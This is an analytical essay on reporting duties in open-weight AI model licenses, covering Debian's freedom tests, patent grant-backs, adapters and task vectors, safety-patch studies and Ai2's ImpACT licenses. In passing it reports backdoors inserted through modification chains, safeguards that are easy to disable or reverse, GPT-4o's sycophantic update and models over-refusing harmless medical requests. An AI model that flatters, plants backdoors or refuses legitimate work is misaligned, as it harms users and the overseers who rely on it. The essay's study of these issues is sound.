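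The dissident test considers someone for whom sending changes back is dangerous rather than impossible. A dissident under a totalitarian government wants to share modified software with fellow dissidents without revealing who changed it, or that they have it at all. Any duty to send the changes to anyone besides the recipients of the software could expose them. According to *How the tests link to the DFSG*, the test came out of a 2002 discussion of a program called mixmaster, as a reason to reject requirements that people submit their changes or identify themselves.

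The FAQ applies the tests to terms much like a safety-reporting clause. It rejects "all bug fixes must be sent to the author", though it allows the author to request them. It also rejects a contract that would require people to report any security flaws they find, reasoning that freedom includes privacy. A clause that required reporting only dangerous failures would therefore meet the same objection, even if its purpose were good.

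One critic, Moen (2007), pointed out in *Question on OSD #5* that the tests have no role in how Debian governs itself and are the personal views of several people on the list. That limits their authority but does not answer the arguments. Another critic, in *Re: Desert island test* (2008), tried to show that the tests rule out too much. If a lunatic threatened to kill anyone who distributed GPL software along with its source, the GPL would be nonfree by the logic of the tests, which nobody in the discussion wanted to accept.

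This reply answers the dissident test better than the desert island test. A hostile enough third party can make any duty dangerous, so danger alone cannot separate free licenses from nonfree ones. But the GPL's duty can be met entirely between the person handing over a copy and the person receiving it, who are already in contact, while a duty to notify an author adds someone who may be out of reach. *Re: Desert island test* (2008), another message in the thread, ties the test to Debian's first guideline, which bars a license from restricting anyone's right to sell or give away the software.

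A license could make an exception for people who cannot send a notice, such as the castaway. The Reciprocal Public License instead forbids anyone who cannot comply with all its terms from using the software. The dissident is harder to protect. Anonymous notices would hide the sender's name, but then the licensor could not tell which users had complied.

### Approval by the Open Source Initiative

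The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which decides which licenses meet its Open Source Definition, approved versions of the Reciprocal Public License both with and without a requirement to notify the licensor. Helmholtz's *Reciprocal Public License 1.1*, an entry in a research metadata catalog, lists the earlier version, which has the requirement, as approved. So two bodies with similar aims reached opposite conclusions about the notice requirement. The OSI's community had also been less troubled by Apple's license. In *APSL 1.2*, Nelson (2001) invited reviews of it on the OSI's license list and said there was no need to repeat Stallman's objection about private use.

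The OSI did not always deliberate for long before approving a license. Perens, in *The Apple Public Source License*, complained that Eric Raymond, a leading promoter of open source, had given Apple's license the open source label before it was ready. The OSI might not approve a reporting duty now. In 2020 someone asked its license list whether a license could require users to give the author information about their use on request. Lamb (2020), in *OSD and Compulsory User Reporting*, replied from an OSI address that "This would not be a compliant license" and cited the desert island test. This was one person's reply on a mailing list, not a formal decision, and it concerned information about use rather than published changes. The Open Source Initiative's *February 2020 License-Discuss Summary* (2020) records nobody defending the idea, though it does record a participant in another discussion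 that month arguing that the OSI need not follow its earlier decisions.

The approval therefore shows that a license with a notice duty was once accepted as open source, but it is weak evidence that another would be.

### Grant-backs in patent licenses

Patent licensors face a similar problem, because a licensee may improve on the invention and end up ahead. A grant-back clause guards against this. Under a non-exclusive grant-back, the licensor may use the improvement, but the licensee may also use it and license it to others. An exclusive grant-back reserves the improvement for the licensor, and an assignment transfers ownership of it. If the hospital firm assigned its warfarin correction to the developer, the firm would need the developer's permission to keep selling it.

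The leading American case, *Transparent-Wrap Machine Corp. v. Stokes & Smith Co.* (1947), concerned an exclusive license to make and sell a packaging machine in North America. The license required the licensee to assign any patents on improvements to the licensor. After several years, the licensor discovered that the licensee had patented some improvements without disclosing or assigning them, and threatened to end the agreement. The licensee sued to have the condition declared illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the condition was not illegal *per se*, meaning illegal regardless of its effects.

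American courts have since judged grant-backs under the "rule of reason", weighing each clause's benefits against its harm to competition. They consider the licensor's market power. They also consider whether the grant-back is exclusive, because a licensee with a non-exclusive grant-back can still sell its improvement to the licensor's rivals.

European law distinguishes more sharply between exclusive and non-exclusive grant-backs. The EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows exceptions for those whose benefits outweigh the harm. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877*, in force since May 1, 2026, exempts whole categories of technology license in advance. It covers licenses between competitors with a combined market share of up to 20%, and between other companies with up to 30% each. Non-exclusive grant-backs can qualify for the exemption, but exclusive grant-backs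 and assignments of the licensee's own improvements cannot, whatever the market shares. The law firm Steptoe's *Licensing Innovation* notes that the previous rules also excluded exclusive grant-backs from the exemption.

An excluded clause can still be legal, but it loses the advance exemption, so someone has to assess its effects individually. The rest of the agreement stays exempt. It is unclear whether the regulation covers open-weight models. It applies to licenses of listed rights, including patents, software copyrights and secret know-how. Published weights are not secret, so a license of weights alone may qualify only if the law treats them as software under copyright.

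### Do grant-backs discourage invention?

In economic theory, a grant-back can either discourage a licensee's research or make it possible. Suppose a licensee can spend 70 on research that will be worth 100 to it if nobody else can use the result, but only 60 if the licensor can use it too. The licensee will do the research without a grant-back but not with one. However, without a grant-back, a licensor that fears being overtaken might refuse to license the technology, leaving no licensee to do the research.

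Simply comparing licensees with and without grant-back clauses would not show whether the clauses reduce invention. Companies choose which terms to accept, so those that agreed to grant-backs might invent less for other reasons.

The hospital firm looked for dosing errors because hospitals would not want a product that made them, and it still benefits from finding an error after reporting it. The corrected answers are more like a patentable improvement because part of their value comes from competitors not having them. A compulsory grant-back would therefore be more likely to discourage the firm from producing the answers than a reporting duty would be to discourage it from looking for errors.

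### A duty limited to safety information

A developer could ask for much less than Apple did by requiring only a private description of dangerous failures, without published weights or any rights in the fix. This would avoid the objection that Stallman considered most serious in 1999, and it would not be a grant-back because it transfers no rights. The objection to central control and Debian's objection would remain. A developer that now uses Apache 2.0 or MIT would probably have to stop calling its license open source. This would not be a problem for developers whose licenses already restrict uses or require reports, as those of the research institute Ai2 did, because those licenses are not open source anyway.

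The older clauses also need changes before they can be used for reporting failures. Technical Pursuit's deadline ran from first deployment, when a company knows what it has changed but may not know what will go wrong. A duty to report failures has to begin when the company discovers one, which gives it an incentive not to look. The hospital firm could avoid the duty by no longer asking pharmacists to test the model. Requiring the firm to report which tests it ran and what they found would reveal that choice but add to its reporting work.

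The fallback in version 1.1, a public post if the developer has gone out of business, is unsuitable for a different reason. Posting publicly is a sensible way to announce a new feature, but attackers could learn from a post how to exploit a dangerous failure. A safety clause would need to name a second recipient that can keep a report confidential.

A failure to report the fix would also be harder to detect than in the packaging-machine case, where the licensee had applied for patents, which are public records. The hospital firm can correct the warfarin error on its own servers without leaving any record the developer could find.

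## What a fine-tuner's safety fix consists of and whether the original developer can use it

If the hospital firm is willing to send its warfarin correction to the original developer, it still has to decide what to send, because the correction exists in several forms, from the pharmacist's question to the new weights. The developer could build some of these into any later model, but others work only with the exact base model the firm started from.

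### What the firm could send

| Item | What the developer could do with it | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that reproduce the error | Confirm the error in its own model and look for similar ones | Patient details, if staff copied a real case |
| An evaluation set (test questions with criteria for a good answer) | Test every future release | The firm's clinical standards and the weaknesses it looks for |
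| Training examples (the corrected answers) | Read them, check them and train any later model on them | The pharmacists' work, which a competitor could also train on |
| A full set of weights | Run the firm's model and work out everything the firm changed | The whole product, and perhaps text from clinical notes |
| A small adapter | Add it to the same base model and test the result | The same as full weights, unless the firm trained the fix separately |
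| A system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every question) | Read it, try it and recommend it to others | How the product works |
| A filter | Offer it alongside the model | The filter's rules, and so how to get around them |

Prompts are the easiest item to send. The firm can usually protect its patients' privacy by describing an invented patient whose case triggers the same error. An evaluation set is more useful because the developer can reuse it, provided it keeps the questions out of its training data. A model trained on the test questions may pass without being any safer on similar ones.

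The corrected answers are the most durable form of the fix because the developer can use them to train a model with a completely different design. Its own pharmacists can also check them. A rival of the hospital firm could use them just as easily, so the firm has more reason to withhold them than any other part of the fix.

System prompts are easy to share, but their effects vary a lot between models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Adding a safety reminder to the prompts of the 17 worst models reduced the share of responses that broke medical ethics rules only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one small medical model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

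Filters can block harmful answers but make a model less useful. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote MedHarm, a set of 1,100 dangerous medical questions, many about doses, poisons and drug interactions. When they put the Llama Guard filter in front of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unsafe answers fell from 1.6% to 0.1%. But the model's score for giving safe and useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because the filter blocked nearly all the MedHarm questions. It also blocked 7.4% of a set of harmless clinical questions. The hospital firm's filter avoids this problem by passing questions to a human, but the developer can't supply a human with a download. Users can also turn a filter off. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call external safeguards trivial to disable for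 anyone who has the model.

### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but many fine-tuners keep the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries.

A low-rank adapter describes a change to all those entries with far fewer numbers. It consists of two thin matrices, one with 4,096 rows and *r* columns and the other with *r* rows and 4,096 columns, where *r* is the adapter's rank. Multiplying them gives a full-sized grid of changes to add to the original matrix. At rank 16, the adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as the original matrix. However, it can only make changes that combine sixteen basic patterns, while full fine-tuning can change each entry independently.

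Anyone with the same base model can load an adapter, test it and remove it. This makes adapters the closest thing to a kernel patch that a fine-tuner can produce. But if the firm trained a single adapter for its whole product, sharing that adapter would give away the product. To share only the warfarin fix, the firm would have to train it as a separate adapter, which it has little reason to do unless it already plans to share. Models can also memorize passages of their training text, so an adapter trained on clinical notes might reveal parts of them.

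*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes an even smaller format, a learned prefix, which is a kind of system prompt made of numbers set by training instead of words. It adds 0.003% to the model's parameters and reduces toxic, biased and harmful output, though somewhat less than an adapter does. Training the prefix requires a safer model to imitate, which a fine-tuner may not have.

### Adding and subtracting weights

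Because a model's weights are numbers, people can subtract the weights of one version from those of another and add the difference to a third. Researchers call this difference a task vector. The example below uses a model with three weights instead of billions.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Firm's model before the fix | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
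| Firm's model after the fix | 2.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| The fix (after minus before) | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.6 |
| Base model plus the fix | 1.9 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

The developer can calculate the fix only if the firm supplies both of its versions. If the firm sends only the final one, the developer can subtract the base model from it and get (+0.4, −1.0, +0.6). That difference contains everything the firm taught the model, including its commercial features, and the developer can't tell from the numbers which part is the warfarin correction.

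A developer can also use subtraction to make a safety patch without already having a fix. It trains a copy of its model to be unsafe, then subtracts the copy's weights from the original's. The difference points from unsafe toward safe behavior, and the developer can add it to other people's fine-tuned versions, often after scaling it to set its strength.

The arithmetic works only if each weight does roughly the same job in both models. If the developer trains a successor from scratch, the third weight may have nothing to do with dosing, and adding 0.6 to it would change something else. If the successor's matrices have a different size, the addition isn't even possible. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) reports that task vectors often fail on a new model because its weights do different jobs. Its partial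 remedy is to run a few examples of the task through the new model to find the direction in which each weight should move, then use the result to mask the old vector. This worked better than simple addition, but a fine-tuner who sent only weights would not have supplied the examples it requires.

Fixes transfer more easily between closely related releases. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) transferred the weight changes produced by fine-tuning between Llama 3.0 and 3.1 without further training, and the results were often about as good as fine-tuning the new version directly. In *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), a safety vector from the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 made the 14-billion-parameter version safer than the smaller model's own vector did. These were the only two models in the study with the same internal width.

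Two patches can also interfere with each other. Suppose another fine-tuner finds the base model too cautious about emergency medicine and sends a patch that lowers the third weight by 0.5. Together, the two patches raise that weight by only 0.1, so most of the warfarin fix disappears. Overlaps between real patches are much harder to see. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) found that the weight changes needed to restore safety differ between subject areas, which contradicts the common assumption that one correction can serve every adapter. A developer that merged fixes from a hospital, a bank and a school would have to test them together, even if each worked alone.

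### Experiments with reusable safety patches

Several groups have tested whether one safety patch can repair many fine-tuned versions of the same model. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) made an adapter by training a weakened model to imitate its safe original, and kept only the layers that reacted most strongly to harmful requests. They made one adapter for each of five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and applied it to four fine-tuned versions of that model. The original models complied with 32.2% of harmful requests on average, the fine-tuned versions with 39.9%, and the patched versions with 28.4%. Accuracy on the fine-tuners' own tasks stayed at about 90%.

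Each patched version also received a small adjustment using a few safety examples from its own field, but most of the benefit came from the adapter. For one Qwen model, the adapter alone cut harmful answers on one test from 49.6% to 36.0%, and the adjustment then cut them to 34.6%.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tried to make a patch that works on much more badly damaged models. Their method alternates between training the model a little further on harmful and ordinary data, which damages it, and training the patch to restore refusals without hurting ordinary tasks. The patch therefore has to work on increasingly damaged models. They tested it on versions of two models that had trained on 100 to 1,000 harmful examples, where older patches had often failed. On one of these versions, 8% to 16% of answers were safe with four earlier merging methods, and all were safe with the new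 patch.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, used public models that other people had made, which is closer to what an original developer would face. They compared the base model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and turned the difference into a rank-1 adapter. Extracting it took a minute or two on one graphics processor. They measured safety, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests, and general ability. On the eight models in their smaller Llama group, the adapter raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, but three of the eight got worse overall when the four measures were weighted equally.

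| Study | Models that received the patch | Safety before and after | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 fine-tuned versions of five models | Harmful requests answered: 39.9% → 28.4% | Average task accuracy unchanged |
| Li, He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B after purely harmful training | Safe answers: 2–18% → 100% | In separate tests, task accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points |
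| Han and Takahashi | Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B | Safety score: 50.9 → 59.3 | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Han and Takahashi | Four relatives of Qwen3.5-27B | Safety score: 52.7 → 58.3 | Many more such refusals, and lower general ability |

The sizes of these effects are uncertain because other AI models judged the answers. Han and Takahashi used three judges, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of items. Wang and colleagues rechecked one model with a second judge, which counted 80 successful attacks in 2,400 tests of its fine-tuned versions, or about 3%, compared with about 43% under their main judge. The patch helped by both judges' measures, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

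The patches in all three studies also move in the opposite direction from the hospital firm's fix. They start with the developer's own model, or a copy that the researchers made from it, and are applied to fine-tuned versions. None of the studies builds an outside fine-tuner's fix into the next base model. The patches also mainly teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The pharmacist's question about warfarin was legitimate, and a patch that made the model refuse it would still leave the pharmacist without a good answer.

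### Reading a patch and testing it

A kernel patch for a memory fault might add one line that checks the length of a message before copying it. A maintainer can read that line, see why it prevents the fault and notice if it does anything else. The maintainer can also ask for a different version or rewrite the line using the same idea.

An adapter gives the developer nothing comparable to read. At rank 16, the part for a single matrix has 131,072 numbers, none with a meaning a reviewer could check, so the developer has to judge the adapter by how the patched model behaves. The developer can ask the warfarin question again, but it also has to find out whether the model now gives worse advice about insulin or refuses to discuss bleeding at all. Han and Takahashi needed 15 benchmarks with more than 12,000 prompts to measure four broad kinds of behavior, none of which was the accuracy of dosing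 advice.

Some changes, such as backdoors, might escape any such test. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and Casper and colleagues warn that long chains of modification make it easier for a participant to insert one. A developer would therefore take a serious risk by merging adapters from strangers, even ones that did well on its tests.

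Training examples and test questions are much closer to source code. A pharmacist at the developer can read a corrected answer and object to it, and the developer can drop bad answers before training. People could still slip in harmful examples, but a reviewer would have a chance of spotting them. A reporting clause that required modified weights would therefore give the developer the form of the fix that is hardest to use, but requiring training data instead would make firms share what they most want to protect.

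### Failures that fine-tuning causes

Many fine-tuners will have no fix to send because their training has made the model less safe, often without their noticing. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless medical questions, and the resulting model complied with 33% to 38% of harmful requests on three tests. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, seven base models with adapters complied with 69.8% of harmful requests when the adapters' training data covered only a subject area, but with only 1.4% when it also included safety examples. Those base models had no safety training to lose, so the 69.8% figure reflects fine-tuners' failure to add it.

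Some of the most striking safety losses occur in medical models. On MedHarm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of questions, while UltraMedical, a medical model from the same Llama family, did so for 61.2%. The figure for another medical version was only 4.8%, so the damage depends heavily on how the fine-tuner trains the model. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical ethics in Japanese conversations, gave two medical models lower safety scores than the Qwen3 models they were fine-tuned from. The gap was larger for the bigger model.

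Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) studied something closer to the warfarin error in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. They gave models clinical cases in which the patient contradicted the objective findings, for instance by denying heavy drinking despite blood tests that suggested it. Qwen3-8B abandoned a correct judgment in 27% of these cases before medical fine-tuning and in half of them afterward. Both versions had done well on clean, textbook-style cases, so a fine-tuner who tested only those would have missed the problem.

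However, fine-tuning doesn't always make models less safe. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts, and seven of the medical ones were safer, including UltraMedical, which did so badly on MedHarm. This is plausibly because every Llama model in the study broke ethical rules in more than 60% of the robot tests, so medical training had few safeguards left to weaken. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found a similar reversal within a single experiment, in which a Llama model trained on math problems looked safer than before on one benchmark and less safe on another.

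Some of the changes also make models too cautious. In Han and Takahashi's audit, four models based on Qwen3-1.7B were on average about as safe as the original but much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The sample is not representative, because they chose well-documented models and deliberately included some whose makers had removed the safeguards.

Fine-tuners' specialized tests are more valuable because benchmarks give conflicting results. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general tests fell by only four points. But when given requests designed to provoke illegal discrimination in lending, it refused none, and 96% of its answers used traits such as sex or religion to justify decisions. The original developer would probably not have written those lending tests, just as it would not have tested warfarin doses with pharmacists.

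A duty to report would therefore give the original developer many descriptions of failures and comparatively few fixes. Many of the failures would occur only in the fine-tuned version, so the developer could not use reports of them to correct an error in the base model. A fine-tuner can usually check whether a failure is of this kind by giving the unmodified model the same prompt.

### What the firm saves by contributing

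A company gains by sending a kernel patch upstream when the work it expects to save, *p* × *n* × *m*, exceeds the cost of contributing plus the value of secrecy, *c* + *s*. For a safety fix, the term most in doubt is *m*, the work saved at each new release.

When the hospital firm adopts a new base model, it has to fine-tune that model to add the other features it needs. It can include the several hundred corrected answers in the training data again with almost no extra work. A corrected answer about warfarin stays usable until medical advice changes, unlike a private kernel patch, which breaks when the code around it changes. The firm also can't skip its safety tests if the developer has included the fix, because its own fine-tuning might bring the error back.

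The numbers below are invented and are in days of work. In this example, the firm will adopt three more base models and would save one day each time if the error were already gone.

| What the firm sends | *p* × *n* × *m* | *c* + *s* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure report | 0.4 × 3 × 1 = 1.2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Send it |
| The corrected answers | 0.6 × 3 × 1 = 1.8 | 4 + 10 = 14 | Keep them |

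The corrected answers are more likely to succeed because they save the developer the work of making its own. But to share them, the firm has to remove patient details and give up an advantage over its competitors. The report is barely worth sending even when the firm has no secret to protect, so a slow or confusing reporting process could easily stop the firm from sending it.

Better tools for moving fine-tuning between models would make a fix easier for the developer to use, but they would also further weaken the firm's incentive to share it. If the firm could carry its weight changes from one release to the next by simple addition, as in the Llama experiment, having the developer adopt the fix would save it even less work.

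Firms that have no fix to contribute have the strongest reason to report an error. If a firm can't repair the error itself and has had to switch off dosing questions altogether, a corrected base model could restore a feature it wants to sell. A firm that uses the base model without fine-tuning would also benefit directly.

### Getting a correction back to users

Even a corrected base model reaches only the people who choose to replace the copy they have. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI returned everyone to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month when they wrote.

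A fine-tuner who replaces the base model has to repeat the training and the tests. Adding an adapter would be less work. Han and Takahashi propose a library with one safety adapter for each family of models, so that a company could identify its base model, load the matching adapter and test the result. *Patching LLM Like Software* suggests using its prefixes as interim fixes between major releases. Such updates would still need testing, because the same patch made three of the eight smaller Llama models worse overall. A hospital that has approved one version of a product may have to approve it again after any change to the model.

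Publishing a patch carries risks. Someone who subtracts a safety adapter instead of adding it may weaken the model's refusals, so Han and Takahashi recommend releasing adapters in stages, after a review of possible misuse. For a general patch like theirs, these precautions probably add little protection, because anyone with the base model can extract a similar direction in minutes. A patch for a specific dangerous failure is riskier to publish because it could help an attacker find that failure in unpatched copies of the model.

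Fine-tuned products add another step. Chae and colleagues propose a safety document for open-weight models that includes a warning that safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to modified versions. The hospital firm would have to adopt the corrected base model, confirm that the correction survived its own fine-tuning, and ship a new version for each of its hospitals to install. If 60% of fine-tuners adopted the update and 60% of their customers installed the result, 36% of the fine-tuners' customers would receive the correction, and the developer would have no direct way to find out which ones.

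## Ai2's ImpACT licenses and their reports on derivative models

In August 2023 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, introduced the ImpACT licenses, which required people to tell Ai2 about the models they built from its models. This is the closest known test of a reporting clause in a model license, but it was brief. Ai2 designed the licenses for its language model OLMo but released OLMo under Apache 2.0, and it moved OLMo's training dataset to different terms after eight months.

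### Three levels of risk

ImpACT is named for impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency, which Ai2 describes as its core values. The licenses cover "artifacts", meaning models and datasets, and "derivatives", meaning what people make from them. Derivatives include fine-tuned models and models trained to imitate another model's output. Ai2 classed each artifact as low, medium or high risk, and the class determined what people could do with it. The technology news site GeekWire reported in 2023 that lawyers, ethicists and scientists would choose the class together. Its example was that public data and health data are both datasets but differ greatly in the harm they can do.

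Ai2 summarizes the main terms on its website. The last row of the table comes from the licenses themselves.

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| May people share the original? | Yes | No | No |
| May they share a derivative? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must they report on a derivative? | Yes, before release | Yes, before release | No |
| Who owns a derivative? | Its maker | Its maker, who must transfer it to Ai2 after a breach | Ai2 |

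All three licenses also ban certain uses, such as weapons, military surveillance and predicting who will commit a crime.

Ai2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) marks the report clause "Intentionally Omitted", so users would have filed no reports on derivatives of the artifacts that Ai2 considered most dangerous. The clause was presumably omitted because the duty to report begins with release, and users of these artifacts may not release anything. Yet Ai2 owns whatever they make, which is an extreme form of grant-back. If the hospital firm had corrected its warfarin error in a high-risk model, Ai2 would have owned the correction without knowing that it existed. Ai2 can demand information about derivatives only after it terminates the license.

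### What a fine-tuner has to report

Suppose instead that the hospital firm starts from a low-risk model. Version 2.0 of Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* took effect on January 8, 2024. The license requires the firm to tell Ai2 its product's intended uses before releasing the product. The firm can complete a form called a Derivative Impact Report or send "substantially similar information in writing". It also agrees that Ai2 may publish this information.

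This clause requires the firm to send a report to the original developer, which the GPL does not, and lets the developer publish it. But the firm would only have to explain that its model answers prescription questions for ward staff. It wouldn't have to mention the warfarin error or send the pharmacists' corrected answers. A separate term requires the firm to include a notice of its modifications with every copy it distributes, but "Fine-tuned on drug references and clinical notes" would probably satisfy that.

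Ai2's *Derivative Impact Report Form* begins with fields for an email address and the full legal name of the person or institution, with the instruction "No nicknames, abbreviations, or aliases, please." The dissident in Debian's thought experiment could not safely give this information. Ai2 says the form has a few short questions about the derivative and how its maker developed it, and takes a few minutes to complete. It compares the completed form to a "light-and-quick" model card, a document that developers often publish to describe a model. According to GeekWire, the reports were to cover intended uses, funding, energy consumption and the origin of the data. None of these descriptions mentions failures, test results or fixes.

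The report is also due too early to cover failures that appear only in use, as is Technical Pursuit's notice. The text of version 1.0 of the medium-risk license appears in maike8888's *hongxi*, a change that a user proposed to a dataset's page on Hugging Face. That version went somewhat further, requiring makers of derivatives to publish their reports without a paywall or a login and to update them after any material change "in any of the reporting categories". The update requirement would cover a newly discovered dosing error only if the form had a category for errors. The low-risk license calls for "good faith efforts" to be open about intended uses but doesn't explicitly require anyone to update a report.

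The reporting duty doesn't apply to many derivatives. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own wards has nothing to report because it doesn't release the model. Apple's 1999 license would have covered that hospital. Private sales are less clear. The low-risk license defines "distribute" broadly enough to include a service that people use over the internet, but the report clause uses the word "releasing" without defining it. In its guidance, Ai2 tells people to report before they release a derivative "publicly", so a firm that sells its model to twenty hospitals under contract could argue that it has never released it publicly.

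The reporting duty may also end with the firm, which has to bind its customers to the list of forbidden uses but not to the reporting clause. If one of the twenty hospitals trains the model further and passes its version to a neighboring clinic, Ai2 may never hear about it.

Ai2's summary makes the reporting duty sound broader than the license does. The summary counts any model trained on Ai2's data as a derivative, along with any application that contains such a model. The license defines a data derivative as a modification of the data, or a work created from it that counts as a copyrighted work under US law. A company that trained a chatbot on the data could conclude from the summary that it owed a report, even though the license might not require one.

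### Protection from lawsuits

A firm that describes its product to Ai2 may fear that somebody will use the description against it in court, especially if Ai2 publishes it. The licenses address this by immediately ending the license of any licensee that starts or joins a lawsuit against another party based on information in that party's impact report.

Suppose a competitor of the hospital firm also builds on the Ai2 model. It reads in the firm's report that the training data included clinical notes, and sues, claiming that some of those notes belonged to it. The competitor would lose its right to use the Ai2 model on the day it filed the suit. Apache 2.0 has a similar term for patents, according to a copy of the license on the machine-learning site DagsHub. Anyone who sues claiming that the licensed software infringes a patent loses the patent licenses that came with the software. The patent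 term is a sensible deterrent because companies that hold software patents often use the licensed software themselves.

The term would do much less about the warfarin error, because a patient who suffers internal bleeding has no Ai2 license to lose, and neither does the patient's insurer or a regulator. It doesn't block any lawsuit. It only discourages suits by other licensees who still need the Ai2 model, since they could lose their license by suing. GeekWire was therefore too generous in calling it a "liability exemption" that might encourage disclosure.

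Ai2 is not a licensee, so the term doesn't restrain it. The license states that reports are not intended to penalize good-faith disclosures, but a firm that reported a forbidden use would give Ai2 a reason to terminate its license. The low-risk license also requires the firm to defend Ai2 against third-party claims that arise because the firm broke the law or violated someone's rights. If a patient sued Ai2 over the firm's product on such grounds, the firm would have to pay for Ai2's defense as well as its own.

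How much a failure report would harm the firm in court depends on what the firm did next. If it kept selling the uncorrected model, the report would help a patient prove that the firm knew of the danger. The firm's internal test records would often prove the same thing, and a court can usually order the firm to produce them once a case is under way. A public report therefore matters most before any lawsuit, because it may be how the patient learns that the error had a known cause. If the firm promptly corrected the error and warned its customers, the report might help its defense.

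### Would a duty to report failures discourage testing?

A duty to report failures gives a firm a reason not to look for them, and the fear of liability makes that reason stronger.

Let *q* be the probability that a round of testing finds a serious error, *b* the value to the firm of finding that error before its customers do, and *t* the cost of the tests. Without a duty to report, the firm gains by testing if

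*q* × *b* > *t*.

Now let *d* be what the firm expects to lose by disclosing the error, through lawsuits, lost sales or both. With a duty to report, the firm gains by testing only if

*q* × (*b* − *d*) > *t*.

The figures below are invented and in thousands of dollars. The tests cost 10 and have a 20% chance of finding a serious error, and finding one is worth 100 to the firm.

| Rule | *d* | *q* × (*b* − *d*) | Worth testing? |
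|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| Public report | 60 | 8 | No |
| Public report, with protection like Ai2's | 55 | 9 | No |
| Confidential report | 20 | 16 | Yes |

The third row assumes that other licensees account for only 5 of the 60, since patients and customers are the greater threat. Keeping the report confidential gives far more protection, because it also keeps the information from people who have no license to lose. Ai2 instead combined narrow protection with a right to publish.

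The size of *d* relative to *b* matters more than the cost of testing. If disclosure would cost the firm more than finding the error is worth, it would do better not to test, even if the tests were free. But a court may hold the firm responsible for an error it didn't know about if a careful company would have found it, and this raises *b*. Hospitals may also refuse to buy a product without test results.

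Ai2's experience provides no evidence on whether firms would avoid looking for failures if they had to report them. Its licenses require fine-tuners to report a model's intended use, which every firm already knows, although a firm can describe it vaguely. Testing whether firms would avoid looking would take a license that required them to report failures.

Such a license would create a similar problem for the original developer. If Ai2 had received ten reports of bad warfarin advice and done nothing, an injured patient could argue that Ai2 knew too. The low-risk license disclaims liability to both licensees and third parties, but a patient who never agreed to it would have good grounds to dispute that term. A developer might therefore prefer not to receive failure reports it lacks the staff to act on.

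### Trust, notice and thirty days

Ai2 relied mainly on goodwill to get the reports. On its website, Ai2 calls the report a "good-faith self-reporting tool" and says it relies on people's "honesty and integrity". Ai2 (2023) also mentioned "public reporting of violations" when it announced the licenses in its newsletter. GeekWire described community oversight as a way to make enforcement manageable.

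Under the low-risk license, Ai2 can still send written notice of a material breach and terminate the license if the licensee doesn't fix the problem within 30 days. If the breach involves a forbidden use, Ai2 may also post a prominent public notice naming the violator, and the license says it may ask a court to order the violation stopped. The license doesn't provide either of these two remedies for a missing report. A firm that ignored the reporting duty would at first face only a letter, and could then comply by filling out the form in a few minutes, so it would have little to gain by reporting earlier.

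It is also unclear whether the reporting duty is a condition or a promise. The license allows people to distribute derivatives "provided that" they pass on the use restrictions and keep the notices. The reporting duty is in a separate clause that begins like a promise. But the whole grant is "subject to" compliance with the agreement, so a court could treat reporting as a condition too.

Version 1.0 of the medium-risk license had a much harsher remedy. Anyone whose use or distribution of a derivative broke the license had to transfer ownership of that derivative to Ai2. Read literally, this term could have required a firm to give up its model because it forgot to submit the form.

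Ai2 may have learned more from its download form than from the reports. The original download page for Dolma collected each visitor's name, organization, location, email address and intended use, then granted access automatically. The form covered people who would never release anything, and it gave Ai2 a way to contact everyone who downloaded directly from Ai2. But people filled it in before they had built anything, so they couldn't describe a failure. A developer with such a list could write to its users six months later and ask what had gone wrong. Ai2 would have needed broader consent for that, because its page asked to use people's details only for legal notices and administrative matters.

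### Where Ai2 used the licenses

The most prominent release under an ImpACT license was Dolma, a dataset of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for training language models. In the paper *Dolma*, Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) classed the dataset as medium risk and told users to submit an impact report whenever they created a derivative. Ai2 also used the medium-risk license for the model Kaleido XL, and visitors to its Hugging Face page had to accept the terms.

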